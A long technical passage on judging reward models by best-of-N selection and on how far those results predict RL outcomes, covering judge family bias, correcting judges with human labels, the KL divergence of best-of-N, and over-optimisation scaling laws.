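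A judge may also share tastes with other models in its family and favor their answers. But it may rate those answers highly because they are good, so comparing its scores for different families can't establish bias. Awuni and colleagues held the answering family fixed and changed the judge. Answers from Qwen 2.5 won 62.0% of comparisons when the judge was also a Qwen model and 54.4% on average with the other three judges, counting ties as half. All four families showed this pattern, with an average gap of 6.7 points. No model judged its own answers. The gap remained after the team controlled for length and several measures of quality, including human verdicts on some of the pairs.

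Other studies also find that judges often, but not always, favour their own answers or those of their model family. With a similar comparison, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.80 and 2.63 points, while the Qwen judge was 2.78 points harsher on its own. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly, weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. *CAREBench* (2026) analysed 7,489 child-safety verdicts by three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and found the models modestly more lenient towards their own families. The size and even the direction of the bias seem to depend on the model and the task, so a developer can't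 correct for it with a published figure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) suggests measuring a particular judge's bias by comparing the marks it gives its own answers with reference marks for the same answers.

Reward models have a similar bias. In an appendix, Malik and colleagues took answers from eight models to 977 prompts and ranked them by the scores of reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. Each group of reward models ranked the answers of its own base model, or of that model's close relatives, higher than the other groups did. The bias was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated the reward models by training data. Training data also had an effect, as reward models trained on the Tulu preference data favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on the other dataset did.

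In best-of-N evaluation, however, the picks and the random answers normally come from the same policy. A judge that favours the policy's family should score both higher, so much of the bias cancels. Less of it cancels if the judge is responding to familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge assigned about twice the probability per token to text from its own family as to text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though they do not claim it is the cause. If judges do prefer familiar text, a Qwen judge might prefer whichever of the policy's answers read most like Qwen's own writing, and a reward model built on Qwen might pick the same ones. Neither experiment tested for this among a single policy's answers, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

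The risk is greatest when only some of the candidates share the judge's family, because a bias shared by all of them has less effect on their ranking. The safest judge comes from a family that supplied neither the candidates' base models nor their training labels. If no such judge is available, the developer can add a second judge from another family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel of judges altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced by family. If two judges rank the candidate reward models differently, people should settle the disagreement.

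### Test the judge on the picks

A judge can be accurate on random answers and still be wrong about most of the answers that a reward model picks. Suppose 5% of the policy's answers are wrong but fluent, and the judge accepts all of them but makes no other mistakes, so it is right about 95% of random answers. Suppose also that the reward model scores these wrong answers above all others. At N = 16, the chance that a pool contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The reward model picks one whenever the pool contains one, so the judge is wrong about 56% of the picks. A developer who checked the judge on 100 random answers would find only about five mistakes and would probably conclude that the judge was excellent.

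The example is extreme, but best-of-N always pushes in this direction because it selects answers that score highly for any reason, including reasons that also fool the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns more generally that results can become biased or unstable when a judge evaluates some answers more accurately than others.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a judge's uneven accuracy can mislead. Fiedler had language models judge the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers, so he could compare the verdicts with the truth. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Mistral Large's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). Those of a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put it 11.5 points behind, even though both Gemma models belong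 to the same family.

Two rates explain the reversal. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Their sum minus one, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so validating it on Qwen's answers alone would have overstated how well it judges Gemma's. Fiedler compared policies, but a judge's error rates can also differ between the answers that two reward models pick.

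The validation set should therefore include a random sample of each candidate reward model's picks. It should also include some random answers, because the lift subtracts the average mark of random answers. The labellers shouldn't know which reward model made a pick or how the judge marked it. The developer can then calculate J separately for each candidate. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J with a confidence interval, and treating an interval that excludes zero as a strong warning. An interval that includes zero doesn't guarantee that the judge will rank the candidates correctly. On maths questions, the interval for Mistral Large included zero and Gemma was ahead by 0.3 points, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 4.6 points behind.

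### Correcting the judge with human labels

The labels collected for validation can also correct the result. Suppose two reward models each pick one answer per prompt for 1,000 prompts, and the judge marks every pick right or wrong. People then label a random 200 of each model's picks.

| | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts, all 1,000 picks | 80% | 84% |
| Judge accepts, the 200 labelled picks | 80% | 85% |
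| People accept, the same 200 picks | 76% | 72% |
| Corrected by prediction-powered inference | 76% | 71% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 76% | 69% |
| Corrected with P's error rates for both | 76% | 83% |

The judge puts Q ahead of P, 84% to 80%. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over all the picks and adds the average of the human's mark minus the judge's on the labelled picks. On those, the judge's marks averaged 4 points higher than the human's for P and 13 points higher for Q. The correction therefore lowers P to 76% and Q to 71%, which puts P ahead by 5 points.

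The second method uses the judge's error rates:

corrected share = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Among P's labelled picks, the judge accepted 144 of the 152 right answers and 16 of the 48 wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 94.7% and its specificity is 66.7%. The corrected share is (0.80 + 0.667 − 1) / (0.947 + 0.667 − 1), or 76%. Among Q's labelled picks, the judge accepted 136 of the 144 right answers but also 34 of the 56 wrong ones, so its specificity is only 39.3%. Q's corrected share is 69%.

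Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every candidate saves labels, but it can make the scores less accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error-rate formula stays valid when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, provided the judge's error rates don't change. In this example, the rates differ between P and Q, so applying P's rates to Q raises Q's score to 83% and increases the error. Fiedler observed the same thing in the biology comparison, where sharing the error rates moved Gemma from 12.7 points behind to 33.

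Separate labels for each candidate avoid this problem, but 200 labels leave a lot of uncertainty. In the example, P's corrected lead of 5 points has a 95% interval of roughly 8 points either way, if the two sets of picks are treated as independent samples. That is enough evidence to distrust Q's apparent lead, but not to conclude that P is better. With the human labels alone, the interval would be nearly 9 points either way, so this judge adds very little information. In one case from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and unlimited verdicts from the judge, about 200 labels are needed to get the interval for one model's accuracy under 10 points wide. The interval for a difference between two models would be wider.

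A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's marks less weight when they are uninformative, so that with a very poor judge the estimate falls back on the human labels. Fiedler found it the most dependable of the corrections he tested. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but with Mistral Large as the judge it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. When J is low or differs greatly between candidates, he advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable estimate. A developer in that position should probably look for a better judge.

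### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A check against a known answer doesn't favor long responses or responses from related models, but it also doesn't assess how the policy reached the answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects best-of-N results. Their team, part of Alibaba's Qwen group, was building process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the whole. They sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, selected some that had the right final answer, and checked the steps by hand. A substantial share contained reasoning errors, and the share was larger on harder problems.

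They then used two tests to compare reward models trained on different step labels. The first was best-of-8 on seven maths benchmarks, judged by whether the final answer was correct. The second was ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution and is scored from 0 to 100.

| Source of the step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Trial continuations, the team's data | 65.9% | 40.1 |
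| A language model's verdicts | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotation | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Trial continuations, the older Math-Shepherd data | 64.3% | 28.9 |

In the trial-continuation method, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step. The team's version uses eight attempts and counts the step as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. The first three reward models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but the fourth is last on both, so a better result on one test does not always mean a worse result on the other. The best-of-8 differences are also small, and a majority vote beat all four models with 66.2%. It is clearer that best-of-8 hardly distinguished between reward models that differed enormously in their ability to find a faulty step.

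This result can arise in two ways. A reward model that accepts faulty reasoning loses no lift when the final answer is right. A reward model that rejects faulty reasoning may pass over a flawed solution with the right answer and pick one with a wrong answer, which lowers its lift. Zhang and colleagues tested the first weakness on solutions with right answers and wrong steps. Nine existing or baseline process reward models found the error in at most 38.2% of cases, averaged over four datasets. The team's two new models found it in 53.9% and 58.1%. Four of the openly available models gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mostly scoring the answer.

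*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to the training data. Even a wrong solution often has many correct steps before its first serious error, so correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones, and the reward model learns to score fluent, locally plausible reasoning too highly. Final answers are still a common measure. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports its best-of-N results as answer accuracy on a set of maths problems, with N from 8 to 128.

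Final-answer checks can also reject correct answers. Malik and colleagues found that differences in rounding, units and answer format caused problems for automatic matching on ordinary users' maths questions. A small language model that compared each answer with the reference also made mistakes, so the researchers verified every item by hand.

Checking only the final number misses errors in the working. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from RL. If users will see only the number, checking it may be enough. If they will read the working or rely on it, she should have people or a strong language model examine the steps in a sample of the picks that pass the check, and compare the candidate reward models on how many of those picks have correct steps.

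## Why should selecting among samples say anything about RL?

RL changes the policy, and in a sense best-of-N does too. Someone who sees only the highest-scoring of 16 answers is in effect using a new model, which gives high-scoring answers more often than the starting policy does. This model requires no training, and the best-of-N lift measures how much better it is than the starting policy. Whether the lift helps predict the results of RL depends on how closely this model resembles the one RL would produce from the same scores.

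### Two ways of reweighting the same answers

Take one answer to a prompt, and let u be the chance that a random answer from the policy scores lower. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write best-of-N and RL in the same form, as multipliers on the probability of each answer. For best-of-N the multiplier is

N × u^(N−1)

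The answer has N chances to be in the sample, and it wins only if the other N − 1 answers all score lower. RL with a KL penalty has an ideal solution, the policy that a perfect training algorithm would reach. Its multiplier is

exp(score / β) / Z

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Both multipliers rise with the score and ignore everything else about the answer, so an error in the scores misleads both methods.

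They don't rise in the same way, though. The table compares them at N = 16, assuming normally distributed scores and choosing β so that both policies have the same KL divergence from the starting policy.

| Answer's position by score | Multiplier, best-of-16 | Multiplier, ideal RL |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0005 | 0.16 |
| Top 10% begins | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Top 1% begins | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Top 0.1% begins | 15.8 | 59 |
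| Top 0.01% begins | 16.0 | 198 |

Best-of-16 almost eliminates mediocre answers, but it can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely, whereas RL has no such cap. The two methods therefore depend on much the same judgements about fairly common good answers, but RL depends far more on how the reward model scores very rare answers, which can include exploits. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* uses the cap to prove that best-of-N multiplies a reward model's pairwise error by at most N. This bound is loose, since a 5% error could become 80% at N = 16, but it does limit the damage from errors on answers the policy almost never produces.

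### The KL divergence of best-of-N

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier over the answers that the new policy gives. For best-of-N, the average of ln u over the picks is −1/N, so

KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is about 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms.) The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so at a given N every reward model is compared fairly, at the same KL. In RL, by contrast, the same β moves the policy further when the reward model's scores are more spread out.

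Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers, starting with the OpenAI summarisation project, treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N raises the better output's probability from 1/2 towards 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing with N.

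The formula fails here because the samples repeat one another. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the true value by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. At N = 16, the error stays below 0.01 nats if no answer is more likely than about 1 in 48,000. Free-form answers of several paragraphs will usually meet that condition. Answers to "What is the capital of France?" will not, and with Gemma 9B as the policy, the formula was already loose at about N = 20. Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when the possible answers form a continuum and each has its own score. No language model strictly meets these conditions, but one with a huge number of unlikely answers comes close.

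For short answers, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only ε, the probability that the starting policy gives to the picked answer:

KL ≈ (1−ε)^N × [ln N + (N−1) ln(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + [1−(1−ε)^N] × ln([1−(1−ε)^N] / ε)

The developer averages this estimate over the picks. With ε = 0.5 and N = 16, it gives 0.69, the correct value for the two-output model. As ε approaches zero, it becomes the usual formula. Its average is conjectured never to fall below the true KL divergence. This has not been proved, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

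### The simplest case in which best-of-N predicts RL

Suppose that, over the policy's answers to one prompt, the reward model's scores and the judge's marks are jointly normal, with standard deviations σ and s respectively and correlation r. Then an answer that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected mark r × s × z above average. We now only need to find how far each method raises the score.

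The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value e(N), which is 1.03 at N = 4 and 1.77 at N = 16. So

best-of-N lift = r × s × e(N)

For ideal RL, multiplying a normal distribution of scores by exp(score / β) gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean that is σ²/β higher. That is a shift of σ/β standard deviations. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so the shift equals √(2 × KL), and

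RL gain = r × s × √(2 × KL)

The two gains differ only in the last factor, which doesn't depend on the reward model.

| N | KL in nats | Best-of-N lift, in units of r × s | Ideal RL gain at the same KL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 93% |

Suppose the judge's marks have a standard deviation s of 2, and two reward models have correlations r of 0.5 and 0.4 with them. Their best-of-16 lifts are 1.77 and 1.41 marks, and their gains after RL to 5 nats are 3.16 and 2.53 marks. Best-of-16 underestimates both gains but preserves their order and their 5-to-4 ratio. Because s depends only on the policy and the judge, it is the same for every reward model, so the test only needs to measure r.

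### Which assumptions are doubtful?

The samples really are independent, because the developer draws them that way. The other assumptions are weaker.

Joint normality is the most obvious assumption to doubt, since a judge that marks answers right or wrong doesn't produce normally distributed marks. The assumption that the same linear relation between scores and marks holds up to the highest scores is a more serious problem, because a reward model can be reliable over most of its range and badly wrong at the top. Best-of-N partly avoids this problem by measuring the lift at a given N directly instead of inferring it from a correlation. But it can't show what happens at scores higher than those of the answers it picks.

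The derivation also compares the reward models at equal KL. If a developer runs RL with the same β and number of steps for each reward model, the policies may still end up at different KL distances from the initial policy, and the weaker reward model could look better only because its policy happened to stop at a more favorable distance.

With more than one prompt, the best-of-N lift averages r × s over the prompts. RL gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary most, because it moves the policy furthest on them. Two reward models with similar lifts can therefore rank in the opposite order after RL.

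Finally, real training doesn't reach the ideal solution. If PPO wastes half of its KL on changes unrelated to the reward, the gains shrink for every candidate. The ranking doesn't change if the waste is the same for all of them, but the theory doesn't guarantee that. There is some evidence that gains in real runs at least grow with KL in the way the theory predicts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The paper suggests this happens because the starting policy isn't already at a maximum of the reward, so a small change to the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. This argument doesn't need normal scores, but it only covers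 small changes, and it concerns the reward model's own score rather than a separate judge's marks.

### How much survives without the normal distribution?

Mroueh shows that the square-root law is an upper bound in a much wider range of cases. If the scores under the starting policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy at a given KL divergence from that policy can raise the average score by more than σ√(2 × KL). The bound applies to any algorithm, including best-of-N and RL.

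Gui and colleagues ignore the size of the scores and look for the policy with the highest win rate against the starting policy at a given KL divergence, with the reward model deciding the winners. That policy is the ideal RL policy for a modified reward, in which each answer's rank u replaces its score. Best-of-N comes within one percentage point of its win rate. The gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons, and it shrinks as N grows. Ordinary RL uses scores rather than ranks, and the difference matters most when a few answers score far above the rest.

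Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with N = exp(KL) and ideal RL become equivalent as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the model picks each token independently of the tokens before it and that the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each token, neither of which is true of real language models and reward models. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the same question for Markov chains, in which each token depends on earlier ones.

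Another of their results needs neither assumption. If a policy stays within the KL limit and gets almost the same average reward as the ideal RL policy, it must also be close to that policy in KL divergence. This matters because the developer's judge is not the reward model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the equivalence result assumes access to the optimal reward, which a developer never has. But if two policies assign nearly the same probabilities to answers, any judge must give them similar average marks, even when the reward that shaped them was faulty. Their average marks differ by at most the range of the marks times √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the two policies. On a scale from 0 to 10, a divergence of 0.02 nats would therefore keep the averages within 1 mark of each other.

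It is less clear that the two policies are that close in practice. Mroueh derives a bound on the divergence between them for finite N and rewards of limited range, but the bound is too loose to help. A policy can reach a KL divergence of ln N only if the reward range is wide compared with the penalty. Under that condition, the bound is at least 13 nats at N = 16, while best-of-16 is only 1.84 nats from the starting policy. The theory gives good reason to expect the two methods to agree, but doesn't guarantee it at the values of N that people use.

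### What happens when optimisation goes too far?

Too much optimisation against a real reward model can make answers worse, whereas in the normal model more optimisation always helps if the correlation is positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, equivalent to the trusted judge. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy by best-of-N and by PPO. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then, with enough optimisation, fell, while the proxy score kept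 rising.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-N: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gold gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here β is a fitted coefficient, not the strength of the KL penalty, and each method has its own α and β. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon over-optimisation reduces the gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the RL curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). The RL formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the team found that the alternatives fitted or extrapolated less well.

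Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before they ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve predicted the new results well.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For RL, a single α fitted every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Larger reward models were therefore harder to over-optimise and gave better results with both best-of-N and RL, which is encouraging for best-of-N evaluation. But the proxies differed only in size, by a factor of up to a thousand. A developer's candidates may be much closer in quality and differ in several ways at once.

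The two coefficients also explain how a ranking can change as optimisation continues. Suppose reward model P has a best-of-N α of 1.0 and a β of 0.2, while Q has 0.85 and 0.1. At N = 16, P leads by 0.99 to 0.97. At N = 1,000, Q leads by 1.48 to 1.25, and P is close to its peak. A developer who tested only at N = 16 would choose P, which would probably be the worse choice if her RL run went well beyond that point.

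Gao and colleagues connect α and β to different kinds of error. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then optimisation selects partly for noise, and only a fixed share of the apparent gain is real. When the noise and the gold score have equal variances, the share is half, which is the joint-normal case again with r = 0.71. Noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops working.

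In one best-of-N example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy had 12 million parameters. The pick at N = 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100 it was an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is also a reward model that makes mistakes, but the experiment treats its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and real human intent as the main limitation of their study.

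### RL pays more KL for the same gain

In these experiments, PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same amount of over-optimisation. Best-of-N stays near the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of N. Each PPO step builds on the one before, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much the two methods optimise.

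The proxy's own score was a better common scale. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. But RL at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-N on the gold score, and it later reached a higher peak. RL won't necessarily reach a higher peak in every run, since best-of-64 beat it in WebGPT.

Two other findings matter when choosing an RL set-up. Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. The authors warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

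### A newer test with larger models

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and did not establish how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used newer models and varied the amount of data. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they stored 8,192 answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and calculated best-of-N gains from these pools with Nakano's estimator.

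Their theory treats the task as picking the best of many normally distributed values with the help of noisy comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

The KL budget limits the real gain up to a point, and the old square-root law holds in that range. After that, the gain is limited by the data, and more optimisation doesn't increase it. In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. The exact shape is less certain than this close fit suggests, because for the smallest proxy a straight line in ln M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better once the labels were noisy.

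This matters when choosing between reward models trained on different amounts of data. With 10,000 comparisons, ln M is 9.2. The full theory lowers this figure by an unknown amount, because comparisons on one prompt only partly carry over to another, but best-of-16, at 1.84 nats, may well still be in the region where KL is the limit. If so, a small N could understate the advantage of the reward model trained on more data, which would become clear only after more optimisation.

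Aouad and colleagues also replaced best-of-N with an approximation of ideal RL, and found the same law. They weighted each stored answer in proportion to exp(score / β) and calculated the weighted average of the gold scores. A developer can do the same with her own candidate pools without any more sampling or judging. For each reward model, she can adjust β until the KL divergence reaches a chosen value, then compare the weighted averages of the judge's marks. If this ranks the reward models differently than best-of-N does, the ranking depends on how the method uses the scores, and she should look at the answers that caused the difference.

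However, neither calculation trains a policy. Both reweight answers already sampled from the starting policy, so their agreement supports the theory of the ideal RL solution but doesn't show whether PPO would reach it. The paper leaves policy training and human preferences to future work. How closely best-of-N agrees with finished RL runs is a separate empirical question.

### How far do RL runs go?

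Best-of-N needs very many samples to reach a large KL divergence, because each extra nat multiplies the number by about 2.7.

| KL to match | N needed |
|---|---|
| 2 nats | about 19 |
| 5 nats | about 400 |
| 10 nats | about 60,000 |
| 20 nats | about 1.3 billion |

Published KL figures for RL runs need careful reading because some are in nats per answer and others in nats per token. For example, *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and harmlessness and adjusts the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target of 0.1. If that target is per answer, it is less than the KL divergence of best-of-2 (0.19 nats). If it is per token, the total for a 100-token answer is 10 nats, about the same as best-of-60,000.

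Frick and colleagues likened best-of-32 sampling to PPO. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of 2.5 nats from the original policy, but Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a PPO run with a similar improvement can have a much larger one. The comparison therefore makes more sense for the amount of useful optimisation than for KL divergence.

A weak penalty lets RL move the policy very far from its starting point. In the normal model, ideal RL ends at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), where β is again the strength of the penalty. With the summarisation project's β of 0.05 and scores with a standard deviation of 1, the formula would give 200 nats. A real run would stop long before that, and the normal model would have broken down too, but no best-of-N test could get close to 200 nats.

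Some runs have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which trains models on long chains of reasoning, omits it as unnecessary because the policy can move far from its starting point during such training. *DAPO* rewards correct final answers with an automatic rule instead of a learned reward model, partly to avoid reward hacking. A developer who wants to train for as long with a learned reward model has much less reason to rely on best-of-16.

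For a run of more ordinary length, the reward model's score is a better guide to choosing N than the KL divergence. Suppose earlier RL runs raised the average score by 1.5 standard deviations, measured across the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so N = 10 applies roughly the same pressure. If the earlier runs raised the score by 3 standard deviations, the matching N is over 400. Few developers would sample that many answers for every prompt, but doing so for a few dozen prompts could show whether the leading candidate's curve is still rising or has begun to fall.

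## Do best-of-N results rank reward models as RL does?

Comparing the two rankings takes at least one RL run per reward model, so the evidence comes from a few experiments, each with two to seventeen reward models. In the largest, best-of-N identified a badly broken reward model. There is less evidence that it can rank good reward models correctly, partly because the good ones produced such similar results in RL.

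### A high correlation that depends on one reward model

Malik and colleagues chose 17 reward models that differed in base model, training data and settings, and tested each in two ways with the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. For best-of-16, the reward model picked from stored answers to prompts from seven benchmarks covering maths, programming, factual questions, instructions and chat. For RL, they ran PPO with a KL penalty of 0.05 on prompts from the preference dataset behind Tulu 3. They tried a range of settings and recorded the checkpoint with the highest average on nine benchmark tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on those tasks, and a version trained by DPO on preference data from the same project averaged 60.3.

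| Reward models | Number | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the policy's own line of models, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Deliberately weak, otherwise like the first group | 3 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| From the policy's own line, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

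The paper lists both scores for every reward model. The correlations below are arithmetic on those scores.

| Reward models included | Correlation between best-of-16 and PPO |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.85 |
| All except the weakest | 0.18 |
| All except the three weak ones | −0.54 |
| The nine strong ones in the first group | −0.11 |

The correlation of 0.85 comes almost entirely from the weakest model. To calculate a correlation, one multiplies each model's distance from the average on one measure by its distance on the other, adds up the products and rescales the total. The weakest model is 29 points below average on best-of-16 and 19 points below on PPO, and its product makes up 90% of the total. Correlating ranks instead of scores removes this effect, because the last model is then only one place behind the next. The rank correlation over all 17 models is 0.13.

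Malik and colleagues trained the three weak models on data with flipped preference labels, to have some bad reward models for comparison, so these weren't realistic candidates. PPO with the worst one lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. The problem was detectable with best-of-16, which is still useful because a developer can reverse her labels by accident and could find the mistake this way before starting an RL run. Best-of-16 is less reliable for detecting milder damage. One of the weak models beat one of the strong ones on best-of-16, by 49.8 to 48.0, but finished 3.8 points behind it after PPO.

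The negative correlation comes instead from the three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the three highest best-of-16 scores, but after PPO they trailed every model in the strong group by at least 3 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this gap to building the reward models on a model from outside the policy's lineage. The gap remained when they repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

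The next table shows what a developer would have got by running PPO with the reward model that had the highest best-of-16 score. This shows more directly than a correlation what she would lose by trusting the test.

| Candidates | PPO score of the best-of-16 winner | Average candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| The 12 in the first two groups | 60.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
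| The nine strong ones | 60.4 | 60.1 | 60.7 |

Choosing from all 17 candidates, she would have done worse than by picking at random, and would have gained only 0.4 points from the RL run. If she had first excluded the reward models with a different base model or different training prompts, she would have finished within 0.3 points of the best. But that exclusion rule comes from these same results, so it needs testing on others.

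### Nine reward models that PPO barely separates

The correlation of −0.11 among the nine strong models is weak evidence that best-of-N fails to rank them as RL does. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.6. The PPO scores also span only 1.2 points, compared with 5.8 for the best-of-16 scores.

Much of that 1.2 may be luck. Two of the nine reward models have the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of epochs in the published table, and the policies trained with them scored 59.5 and 60.3. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.57 points between reward models made by the same recipe, compared with 0.39 across all nine, though one pair gives only a rough estimate. Repeating a recipe therefore seems to change the PPO score about as much as changing the recipe does. No test of the reward model could predict whatever part of the variation comes from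 the PPO runs themselves.

Two features of the scoring make the comparison even harder to interpret. The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different sets of tasks, so a reward model that is unusually good at a task in only one set will look inconsistent. The team also recorded the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would get its peak score. That is fair for a developer who also watches checkpoints and stops in time, but it hides how soon each reward model leads to over-optimisation.

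Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO results level off once a reward model is reasonably good. They note that Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, likewise found that reward models with different accuracies did about equally well in PPO. If a developer's own runs show the same pattern, picking the worse of two good reward models would do little harm, and she could reasonably choose the one that is cheaper to run.

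### Six reward models that PPO separates widely

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test in which the choice of reward model made a very large difference. The test used 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of the points that user wanted the answer to cover. The team chose a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, so that any gain would reflect the reward model's guidance more than the policy's own ability. Six reward models from two families, Skywork and InternLM2, each picked one of the policy's 16 answers to each question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then graded the picks against the user's list.

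The team also ran PPO with each reward model, using separate data from the same source and no KL penalty. Each trained policy answered the 2,830 questions once, and the same judge marked its answers in the same way. The table shows averages over three subject areas. The pairwise accuracy figures are for the benchmark's prepared answer pairs.

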